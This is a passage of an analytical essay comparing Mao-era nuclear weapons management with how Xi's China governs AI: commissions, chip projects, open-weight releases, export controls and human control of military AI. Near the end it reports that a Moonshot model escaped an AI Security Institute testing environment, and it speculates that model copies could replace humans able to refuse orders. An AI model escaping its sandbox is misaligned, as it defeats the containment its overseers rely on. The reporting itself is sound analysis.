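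China's state investment in AI is large, but the available figures don't show that the state outspends American companies. State-guided funds put more than $184 billion into Chinese AI companies between 2000 and 2023, according to economists cited in a New York Times report that the Greek news site Enikos summarized. American private investment in AI came to $285 billion in 2025 alone. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because the Chinese figure leaves out company spending and the hundreds of billions of dollars that the government and state banks promised in 2025. Still, they help explain why Beijing wants private money in the system.

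### Who directs AI policy

China's first big push on AI came from the state rather than the Party. The State Council issued a national AI plan in 2017, and ministries, local governments and companies hurried to take part. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls these years the "Go-Go Era", a period of state planning, heavy investment and very little regulation. Since then, Xi has moved more control over science policy from the state to the Party.

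| Body | Answers to | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Politburo and its Standing Committee | Formally the Central Committee; Xi leads both | Approve national strategy |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Xi and the Standing Committee | Proposes strategy and chooses major research projects |
| State Council | Party leadership; Premier Li Qiang heads it | Issues national policies and supervises the ministries |
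| Ministry of Science and Technology | State Council and the Central Science and Technology Commission | Serves as the commission's secretariat and manages the new whole-nation system |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | State Council | Promotes AI in industry and sets standards |
| Cyberspace Administration | A Party commission that Xi chairs | Regulates online content and public AI services |

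The Central Science and Technology Commission, created in 2023, most closely resembles Zhou's commission. It replaced four state leading groups on science, including one that the premier had chaired. Its published duties are to discuss national science strategies and major policies, strengthen the Party's leadership over science, decide on strategic research tasks, and coordinate organizations such as the national laboratories. Cheung expects the commission to settle disagreements among agencies over a strategy before the strategy goes to the Standing Committee for approval.

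The commission's head is Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and Standing Committee member who trained as a materials scientist. According to Cheung, Ding spent ten years as Xi's chief of staff. His role as head became public only in June 2024, more than a year after the commission was created, and Reuters still described him as its head in December 2025. Xinhua's reports on his 2026 speeches list his better-known posts but omit this one.

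The names of most other members are secret. The natural resources ministry has disclosed that its minister is one, which suggests a broad membership, since that ministry is not a leading science agency. Cheung thinks the science minister, Yin Hejun, almost certainly belongs too. According to a Beijing city agency, the commission had held three full meetings by the start of 2024. Only one of the major projects it approved, on deep-earth minerals, had become public by the time Cheung wrote. By mid-2024, more than ten provinces had copied the arrangement with their own science commissions, many led jointly by the provincial Party secretary and governor.

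The science ministry gives Ding a far larger staff than Zhou's small office had. Before the 2023 reforms, the ministry had 364 official positions, and more than 1,000 people including its affiliated organizations. But many scientists resent the ministry because officials with little scientific expertise control research money.

Cheung concludes that Xi still has final decision-making authority. He reasons that Xi leads both the Party and the Central Military Commission, so Ding's commission must report to him, directly or through a body he heads. Cheung also cites a report in which the science ministry told officials to study the "spirit" of the first meeting of Ding's commission alongside Xi's instructions. This is good evidence of Xi's rank, but it doesn't show how often he changes proposals from Ding's commission. Its minutes are not public, and Cheung describes no dispute inside it.

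No separate Party commission for AI seems to have appeared by late November 2026. The main new organization that autumn was National Data Group, a state-owned company that will gather data and make it available across industries and regions. Ding attended its launch on 20 October. He called the group's creation an important strategic decision at the highest level of the state, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. The body that supervises central state-owned companies oversees the group for the State Council, while the National Data Administration, a government agency set up in 2023, continues to write the rules, according to The News' *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy*.

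### From Xi's instructions to a ministry's plan

On 25 April 2025 Xi gave the Politburo his most detailed instructions on AI so far, at a study session, where members hear an expert's lecture and a speech from Xi. It was the Politburo's second study session on AI, after one in October 2018. No other frontier technology has had two, according to a July 2026 summary in Taiwan's UDN.

In 2018 Xi called AI a "lead goose" that would pull other industries along. In 2025 he told officials to make full use of the new whole-nation system, concentrate on advanced chips and basic software, and build AI hardware and software that China could control itself. He wanted companies to lead the cooperation between industry, universities and laboratories. He also called for coordinated construction of computing centers, more data sharing and closer regulation. Four days later he visited an AI incubator in Shanghai.

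Within weeks, leaders in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong held special meetings to discuss the instructions, Lingua Sinica reported. The site treats these meetings as an example of *biaotai*, the custom in which officials publicly declare their support for a leader's line. Such declarations prove that officials had received the instructions, but not that they had changed their budgets.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology went further. On 3 June its minister, Li Lecheng, held a leadership meeting to turn Xi's "important instructions" into a program of work. Johnson (2025), in *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’*, sets out the result:

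- more computing power, better industrial data, and closer coordination between general AI models and models for particular industries
- faster use of large models in factories
- technical standards, ethics rules and checks on risk, including ways to detect synthetic media
- tax incentives, capital and open-source platforms for specialized AI companies

Xi had named broad goals and the ministry chose many of the measures, but the minister presented the whole program as obedience to Xi. An outsider therefore can't tell which items the ministry had been planning anyway. Johnson's account also covers only what the ministry intended as of June 2025, not what it later achieved.

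In August the State Council issued a broader policy called "AI Plus", with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. It calls for agencies and companies to spread AI through industry, public services and government. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the leadership wants both to spread AI widely and to control general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work.

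Private companies have reasons to cooperate with the state, and some are required to. Johnson writes that a 2025 intellectual property plan requires companies in major state projects to put proprietary technology into national pools. He expects companies such as DeepSeek, a private developer that became famous for its models in early 2025, to share data and adjust their research to state priorities in return for capital and contracts. This is partly a forecast. State media had praised DeepSeek as eligible for support, but that doesn't show that the company takes orders about what to build.

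### Too much enthusiasm

By January 2026 Xi was trying to restrain some of the spending. At the meeting where he pressed ministers for a whole-of-nation effort, he also warned that China "must not blindly or recklessly rush in all at once", Tom's Hardware reported. He was warning provincial governments, which tend to compete for whichever industry Beijing has just favored.

Xi still favored concentrating resources on major projects. In February he visited a technology park outside Beijing and told businesspeople, researchers and officials to make full use of China's ability to do so, according to Enikos. The city government was giving companies there free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars.

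Ding repeated the message at a meeting of the country's leading scientists on 9 July. According to Xinhua's Chinese report, he called the Party's leadership China's greatest political advantage and said the new whole-nation system would guarantee self-reliance in technology. The shorter English version, Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses implementation of sci-tech policies for greater self-reliance* (2026), leaves out the remark about the Party's leadership and describes the system as a way to mobilize resources nationwide, which makes the speech seem more managerial.

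The Party and the State Council issued new guidelines on 9 October that again promised to use the system for core technologies. They also told officials to avoid bubbles and "swarm-like" rushes into high-tech industries, and threatened to hold them accountable for major losses from blind investment, according to Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*. The leadership probably made this threat because Xi's warning in January had not worked. Provinces had followed his call to develop AI more eagerly than his request to be selective.

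### The chipmaking effort

The closest current parallel to the bomb program is an attempt to build a machine that makes advanced chips. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) describes a secret project in Shenzhen to copy extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses very short-wavelength light to print tiny circuits on silicon. The Dutch company ASML, the only commercial maker of these machines, has never sold one to a customer in China, because the United States pressed the Dutch government to block the sales.

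According to two people with knowledge of the project, a team of former ASML engineers finished a prototype in early 2025. The machine fills almost an entire factory floor. It produces the right light but had not made a working chip by December 2025. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The organization resembles the bomb program in several ways. Recruits received identification cards in false names, and even those who already knew each other from ASML had to use the aliases at work. Huawei, a private electronics company, coordinates a network of companies and state institutes with thousands of engineers. It keeps its own teams separate from one another, and some employees sleep at their workplaces during the week. Huawei's chief executive, Ren Zhengfei, briefs senior leaders on progress, according to one of the sources.

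Party leaders in 1961 could simply transfer the people they wanted, whereas the project offers signing bonuses that start at 3 million to 5 million yuan. It also buys parts from old ASML machines on the secondhand market. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them while cameras film each desk, and they earn bonuses when they succeed.

Who runs the project is less certain than how it works. Reuters reports that the Chinese government runs it as part of a national chip strategy, which state media say Ding leads. That is not evidence that Ding's commission chose the design, appointed Huawei or gives the engineers orders. Most of the inside details come from a few unnamed people, and neither the Chinese authorities nor Huawei answered Reuters' questions.

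The prototype also doesn't prove the effort will succeed. ASML had its first prototype in 2001, but it took until 2019 to produce commercial chips. China may need less time because it is copying a machine that already works, but its engineers have struggled to match the precision optics that ASML buys from Zeiss in Germany. Better chips would give China more computing power for AI, but it would still have to build a working AI system.

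Reuters' sources, not a Chinese official, made the Manhattan Project comparison. Xi's 2018 remark in Wuhan is a clearer example of a leader using Two Bombs, One Satellite to call for self-reliance in technology. In 2016 he told scientists that the ability to "concentrate our efforts on doing big things" was a "magic weapon". But in the published reports of their main instructions on AI since 2025, Xi and Ding use the newer term and don't mention the bomb.

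Talk about breaking foreign control also covers more than AI. In November 2026 Ding toured Jiangxi province and said that China must achieve breakthroughs wherever others have it by the throat. UDN's *美中AI競爭加劇 丁薛祥：哪裡卡脖子就突破哪* ("As US-China AI competition grows, Ding Xuexiang calls for breakthroughs wherever China is being choked") presented this as part of the AI race, but the places he visited included a pig-genetics laboratory and a copper company.

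### Human control and military AI

In his Shanghai speech on 17 July 2026, Xi said AI must always remain under human control and called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026). These measures would give regulators ways to notice and contain a dangerous system. Xi also objected to countries stretching the idea of national security too far in AI, a complaint that fits American limits on chip exports. Xinhua's summary of the speech includes no rule for weapons and names no office that would have to approve a military system's actions.

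Premier Li Qiang made a similar appeal on 3 November at an internet conference in Wuzhen, where he asked other countries to keep humans in control of intelligent machines (The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs* (2026)).

The military question came up more directly when Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterward that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports Xinhua's account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. That wording is broader and doesn't mention military decisions.

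The agreement did not appear in any written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent may have described it accurately, but without a text nobody can check what counts as a "major" action or how much a human must do. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organization, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions must stay with people.

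Xi made a narrower commitment in November 2024, when, according to the White House, he and Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither that statement nor Bessent's account identifies which humans in China would decide. Within the armed forces, the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, is responsible for this question, rather than Ding's commission, whose work Cheung describes as mostly civilian.

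## Does the precedent carry over to AI?

The history of Two Bombs, One Satellite supports opposite predictions about AI. Committees, ministries and army units did nearly all of the program's daily work, which suggests that institutions would share control of AI. But during the program's crises, people were in the end safe only if Mao wanted them to be, which suggests that the leader would keep control. No published author appears to have made either argument in full, so the numbered versions below combine historians' claims about Mao with inferences about AI that those historians did not make.

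### Two arguments from one history

The institutional argument goes like this:

1. Mao left the management of the weapons program to Zhou's commission and the officials who worked with it.
2. That arrangement survived the Cultural Revolution.
3. It survived because of how it was built: it had set procedures, expert managers and the army's protection.
4. AI in China is similar in the respects that mattered.
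5. So Party and state institutions would share control of Chinese AI with the leader.

Most of the historical part of this argument comes from TDHJ, which credits the Politburo and the army with protecting the program from Mao. Cheung connects the history to the present, writing that the creation of the Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023 brought the leadership of Chinese technology "almost full circle" to its Cold War origins. But he describes those origins as a "highly centralized party-led apparatus", and such an apparatus could just as easily serve one man.

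The personal argument uses the same events:

1. Every important protection for the program depended on Mao's approval.
2. Mao could remove its managers whenever he liked.
3. A leader with those two powers controls a program, whatever body runs it.
4. Xi has both powers over the people who develop AI in China.
5. So Xi would control Chinese AI, whatever body ran it.

The personal argument is logically stronger because its conclusion follows if the other four statements are true. The institutional argument has premises about management but a conclusion about control, which also includes choosing the goals and commanding the finished product. Zhou's commission managed the bomb project for years without ever commanding a missile. Even if all its premises were true, the institutional argument would show only that institutions would manage Chinese AI, and someone else could still decide what it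 was for.

### Did institutions protect the program?

Mao did leave management to others. Even when he chose the season for the first test, he picked from options that Zhou had prepared.

It is less clear that the arrangement survived. The hydrogen bomb and the satellite arrived on time, but by the end of 1969 only two of the commission's fifteen founding members were still doing the work the Party had chosen them for. Zhou's commission depended on the power its members brought from their other posts. A finance minister, for example, was useful because he ran the finance ministry. That made the commission less able to outlive its members than an institution such as a court, where the power belongs to the seat. As the ministers fell, army officers took over much of their work, so the program finished the decade under a different arrangement from the one the Party had set up in 1962.

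The claim about *why* the program survived is the weakest part of the argument. TDHJ supports it by comparing the land-based weapons with the submarine-launched missile, which belonged to the navy. TDHJ argues that the navy had weaker institutions than the rest of the armed forces and so suffered the full force of the Cultural Revolution. The comparison is useful because both projects had the same leader. But TDHJ gives no dates or incidents for the navy's troubles, and the submarine was harder to build. The submarine project also had some of the same protection as the land-based weapons. According to the usual Chinese accounts, Nie Rongzhen signed a letter in the Central Military Commission's name in August 1967 telling everyone working on the submarine to continue.

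A project that lost Mao's interest is a better test. Chinese accounts usually say that he approved a plan in July 1970 to put astronauts into orbit, and that the army-run academy behind the satellite began to design a capsule. The project faded within two years. In these accounts, Mao remarked that China should deal with matters on earth first. His attitude was not the only cause, because money was short and Lin Biao's allies in the air force, who were choosing the astronauts, lost power with him in 1971. But the project failed even though it had a strong institution behind it.

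Supporting the institutional argument requires an example of a weapons project that officials continued even though Mao wanted to stop it, and none is known.

### Did Mao's power amount to control?

The claim that every protection depended on Mao holds up well, because Zhou relied on people's belief that Mao would back him even when he acted without asking Mao. But needing a leader's approval for everything only gives that leader a veto. He can use it to stop things, but it doesn't help him work out what to do instead. Mao could have rejected the 1956 science plan, for example, but Qian Xuesen and his colleagues put missiles ahead of aircraft in it.

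Mao could also remove almost anyone, though doing so sometimes had drawbacks for him. After the Politburo denounced Zhou in 1973, Mao kept him as premier, probably in part because he had nobody as capable to run the government. Most managers, including Nie, were easier to replace.

These powers are not enough for control, which is where the personal argument goes wrong. A leader can punish people only for what he finds out about, and his power to punish them gives them a reason to hide things. In 1958 Mao could dismiss any provincial leader in China, yet many of them sent him invented harvest figures.

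The Daily Economy's *China's AI Hype Echoes Mao's 'Satellite' Era* compares Chinese enthusiasm for AI with the harvest claims made under Mao. It argues that rivalry with the United States, rather than demand at home, drives China's investment in AI, as it drove the bomb program. The comparison goes too far, because anyone can download and test many Chinese models, while Mao had no independent check on the harvest figures. But it does illustrate a real weakness of personal control, since frightened managers send unreliable reports.

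Hu Jintao later had a similar problem with a weapon. In January 2011, China's J-20 stealth fighter made its first flight while the US defense secretary, Robert Gates, was in Beijing. When Gates mentioned the flight, Hu and the civilian officials beside him seemed not to have known about it, even though Hu chaired the Central Military Commission and could have dismissed the officers responsible. Supporters of the personal argument can answer that Xi has since reorganized the armed forces and would not be surprised in the same way. They may be right, but then his personal control depends on institutions that report to him honestly.

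Xi can clearly remove officials. In 2023 he replaced his defense minister, Li Shangfu, after about seven months. The state can also punish private companies that displease it. In November 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, days after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had criticized them in public. But the state can't order a company's engineers to make a discovery.

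### Whether Xi has a Zhou

Xi's nearest equivalent to Zhou is Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who heads the Central Science and Technology Commission. Zhou had been a senior Party leader since the 1920s and for a time in the early 1930s outranked Mao, whereas Ding rose as an aide and has never governed a province. StratNews Global, which carried Reuters' report on China's secret chipmaking project, calls Ding a Xi "confidant". Zhou was also premier, so the ministers on his commission already worked for him, while Ding is one of several vice-premiers under Li Qiang.

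This difference supports the personal argument less than it may seem to. Ding lacks Zhou's standing, but that standing never let Zhou refuse Mao, so its absence doesn't remove an effective check on the leader.

Political standing matters more for settling disputes. Marshals and faction leaders listened to Zhou partly because he had been important for longer than most of them had been in politics. Ding would probably need Xi's backing to overrule a general or another member of the Standing Committee. More disputes would then reach Xi, who would have less time to understand each one, so his control would become more personal but not necessarily more effective.

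### Other authors on the nuclear comparison

Writers who compare AI with the bomb usually mean the American program, not Mao's. The National Interest (2025) argues that Washington misunderstands its own Manhattan Project, and that China is the country applying the lessons of building the bomb to AI. Jiang, who writes about China's program, claims that its methods hold lessons for advanced weapons, defense reform and even wider fields. This claim is broad enough to include AI but too general to test.

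Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University reject the comparison between AI and nuclear technology in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Getting past the trap of the nuclear-technology analogy", 2025). They argue that it rests on two mistakes. The first is to assume that the two are alike because each stood out from the other technologies of its time. The second is to treat the rivalry between China and the United States as a second Cold War, which overlooks companies and other countries.

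Su and Jia borrow a contrast from the American environmentalist Denis Hayes, who argued in 1977 that nuclear power needs a central authority while solar power suits looser organization. They think AI is more like solar power. Nuclear regulators know what the danger is but not always where it is. With AI, neither regulators nor developers can predict what the danger will be, which Su and Jia call "common ignorance".

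Most critics of the comparison ask whether the world could control AI as it tries to control nuclear material. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, think an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would work badly. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) gives three reasons: AI has many more uses, it has no ingredient as easy to withhold as enriched uranium, and its value grows gradually. These critics don't settle who would control Chinese AI, because inspectors could fail to track AI models around the world even if Xi completely controlled those in China. Their points about the technology are still relevant to that question.

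Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons involved disagreement about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of the technology was, and governments had to negotiate it. RWTH Aachen, a German university, published this point in reply to the common objection that nuclear technology differs from AI because its peaceful and dangerous uses were easy to tell apart.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) makes the most careful case for continuing to compare AI with nuclear technology. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many use the history to supply concepts, warn against past mistakes or make bold proposals thinkable, and none of these uses requires the technologies to be very similar. The cases she describes are mainly American, Soviet or international, and the one that involves China is about American cooperation on nuclear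 safety.

Hatz's defense does not cover the institutional argument. She says that transferring a nuclear policy directly to AI would require the two technologies to be closely similar, and the institutional argument is a transfer of this kind because its conclusion is that an arrangement from the 1960s would work again. The argument therefore depends on whether AI shares the features that made the bomb manageable.

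### Customers and employers

The state was the only customer for the bomb. It paid for the nuclear program, whose cost TDHJ puts at about 10.7 billion yuan in 1957 prices, and the armed forces took the product. But AI developers can earn money from millions of people and businesses. Xiaomi puts AI into its phones and cars, and Alibaba sells it through its cloud computing business. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its research. A company with its own money can start a project that no leader or ministry has ordered, which tends to give firms more control.

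AI's many uses also give more officials a stake in it, which pushes some control toward institutions. Health, education and industry officials had little reason to care how a warhead worked, but they will want a say over a system that advises patients, teaches children or runs a factory.

In the 1960s the state also employed the people who did the work. The Central Committee could transfer 86 senior specialists to the Second Ministry with a single order. An AI engineer at a private company can resign and join a competitor, so managers have to offer pay and interesting work to keep engineers. As a result, firms make more of the technical decisions than the Second Ministry's plants did.

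The state still decides many of the conditions those firms work under. In an article on China's plans for general intelligence, Johnson (2025) says the government builds computing centers, funds research and sets standards for testing models, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products at scale. In an earlier article on industrial policy, he argues that the Party is creating a "replicable model" through routine rules and incentives. If he is right, ministries may be gaining influence even though Xi started the process with a campaign.

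Owners of AI companies can't do whatever they want either. Beijing forced Meta to unwind its purchase of Manus, a startup with Chinese roots that makes AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). Being able to cancel a sale gives the government a powerful veto, but the company still decides what to develop next.

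### Secrecy and published weights

Unlike weapons laboratories, which keep their work secret, most Chinese AI laboratories release their models with open weights (The News International, *China may restrict access to its most advanced AI models*, 2026). Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers and change how it behaves. Once a company has published them, neither the company nor Xi can take them back, so control shifts from both to users around the world.

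Officials began to reconsider this openness in 2026. By early July the Ministry of Commerce had spent a month meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and the startup Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their best models, including unreleased ones. They also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026) adds that officials considered restricting who could fund Chinese AI startups, but had not decided on any of these measures.

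On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft of export controls that covered 23 AI technologies. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, lists thresholds that could bring a model under the rules:

- training that took 10<sup>26</sup> basic calculations
- two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights
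- a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards

The draft would still let foreigners use a restricted model through a website, an app or a connection to their own software. A company that sells access this way keeps the weights on its own computers, so it can cut off a customer, and the Chinese state can tell it to do so. If the company published the weights, neither it nor the state could cut off the people who had downloaded them.

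Several developers changed how they released models around this time. The details in the table come from *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, by Luz Ding and Mark Anderson, except those on DeepSeek and MiniMax, which come from The Business Times.

| Developer | Model | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Latest flagship Qwen | Kept the weights private |
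| Tencent | Hy4 | Reduced its hacking abilities before release |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Took a similar approach to Tencent's |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Reviewed security and warned organizations about weaknesses in their systems, then published the weights in August |
| DeepSeek and MiniMax | Not named | Completed state registration and procedures for publishing models and allowing use abroad |

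The companies may have done some of this because they expected rules requiring it, but they also had their own reasons. Alibaba can charge more easily for a model that it doesn't give away. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, warned that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a point where they could do harm. In October the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organizations in 14 countries.

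A social media account linked to state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had received clearance. Neither company immediately answered questions, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use*. The reports don't name the office that cleared the models, so the decision could have been routine paperwork or a matter senior leaders discussed. The reports do suggest that developers already needed the state's clearance before the draft became law.

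The 2026 changes began to move control back from foreign users to Chinese companies, and from companies to ministries. These reports don't show Xi choosing which models to release. According to The Business Times, the same account said that government departments had worked on the draft since the first half of the year and taken comments from research institutions and companies. The people behind the account had a reason to make the process look consultative, but the July meetings support their description.

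The changes also weaken the contrast with nuclear secrecy that Su and Jia drew in 2025. Su and Jia warned that thinking of AI as a nuclear technology would lead governments to treat it as a security matter and make it less open. Something close to that happened in 2026, though probably more because hacking tools spread than because of a historical comparison.

### Uranium and chips

A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and in 1964 China's enriched uranium came from one state plant, at Lanzhou. Whoever controlled that plant could limit the number of bombs. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent for AI. AI Frontiers points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best ones using ASML's machines, but that smugglers have still brought many Nvidia chips into China.

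Hatz reports two other limits to the comparison. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Uranium also has no counterpart to published weights, which let people use a model without training it. Even a government that controlled every large computing center in the country could fail to control a model that people had already copied.

For now, China's dependence on foreign chips gives foreign governments some of the control. Washington can slow Chinese developers in a way that nobody could slow Mao's program after 1960. The chip shortage also helps officials within China, because a company that can't buy enough chips abroad has more reason to seek time in a state computing center.

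The secret project to build a chipmaking machine could strengthen that position. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* quotes a person familiar with the project who says China wants the United States "100% kicked out" of its supply chains. If the project worked and the state rationed the resulting chips, Beijing would have something closer to the Lanzhou plant, and a leader or ministry could decide which companies trained large models.

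That remains some way off. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* argues that Chinese efforts have not meaningfully narrowed the gap with ASML and that China's best-known advanced chips were made with older ASML machines it had stockpiled. The later prototype in Shenzhen is a real step but is unfinished. Because Huawei, a private company, is coordinating the project, success would not automatically give officials control of the chips.

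### A visible test and gradual progress

An atomic test is easy for a leader to judge because the device either explodes or fails. The test gave Zhou's commission a date to work toward and Mao a clear choice about when to reveal the bomb. AI has no comparable event. AI Frontiers argues that even a crude nuclear weapon changes a country's position, while a model is useful in proportion to how well it performs.

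A leader without a clear test has to rely on people who can measure progress, which pushes control toward company researchers and the officials who design evaluations. The draft export rules show the difficulty, because their drafters had to choose their own thresholds. A model could meet the leaderboard threshold one month and fall below it the next because a foreign competitor released a better model.

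MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence will win the AI contest, as in a race for the atomic bomb. AI Frontiers says superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but that this is unproven. A Chinese leader who believed in such an advantage, even wrongly, would have good reason to move AI work into a secret state program and make the main decisions himself.

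### Crews and software

Firing one of Mao's missiles would have taken several separate groups of soldiers, any of which could have delayed or refused. AI may remove many of those chances to delay or refuse. A few people with the right access could direct thousands of copies of a model. The copies would not have to agree with each other, and the threat of a court-martial would not deter them. The risk would be greatest if the models did work that now requires police, censors or soldiers.

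This difference most strongly supports the argument for personal control by the leader. That argument is weak when he needs many people to carry out his decisions and report the results truthfully. If software could do both jobs, he would need fewer people.

Xi would still need some engineers to maintain the data centers and someone to hold the passwords. If those people work for a company, the company might have more practical power over the system than Xi, at least until he sent in soldiers. He could put trusted officers in charge of access, but he would then depend on them, much as Mao depended on the army.

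Software can also escape everyone's control. Ding and Anderson report that Moonshot's Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment from Britain's AI Security Institute, although it did not try to break into other companies' websites. Warheads can't move on their own, so Mao's China had no experience of this kind of risk, and we can't learn from its history whether a leader, a ministry or a company would handle it best.

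### One successful case

It is very hard to separate the effects of the commission's design from those of Zhou's skill or Mao's support, because China had only one nuclear program, and it had all three during its best years. We can't see what would have happened if Zhou had died in 1966, or if Mao had lost interest in the bomb. Hatz notes that other scholars have raised this problem about nuclear history in general, since there is a single case, the record may be biased, and nobody can rerun events with one thing changed.

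People study the program because it worked, which biases them toward treating its features as causes of its success. If the hydrogen bomb had failed in 1967, historians might now blame the same small commission and its dependence on a few busy men.

Comparing projects within China helps a little. Missiles did better than aircraft, the satellite did better than the astronaut project, and work that was nearly finished in 1966 did better than long-term work. But the same few leaders ran all of these projects in the same years, so they aren't independent cases.

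China's program is a single case, but it is enough to refute the claim that a country under one man's rule can't complete a very complicated technical project. It also refutes the claim that a successful project must have had institutions strong enough to resist the leader. We can't infer from one case how often such projects would succeed, and the next leader to try might have a less capable premier or choose a worse technology.

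Hatz also warns that the most relevant comparison may change faster than researchers can publish. In mid-2025, AI in China looked very unlike the bomb because companies gave away so many models. By November 2026, Alibaba was keeping its best model's weights private and the government was drafting limits on exports.
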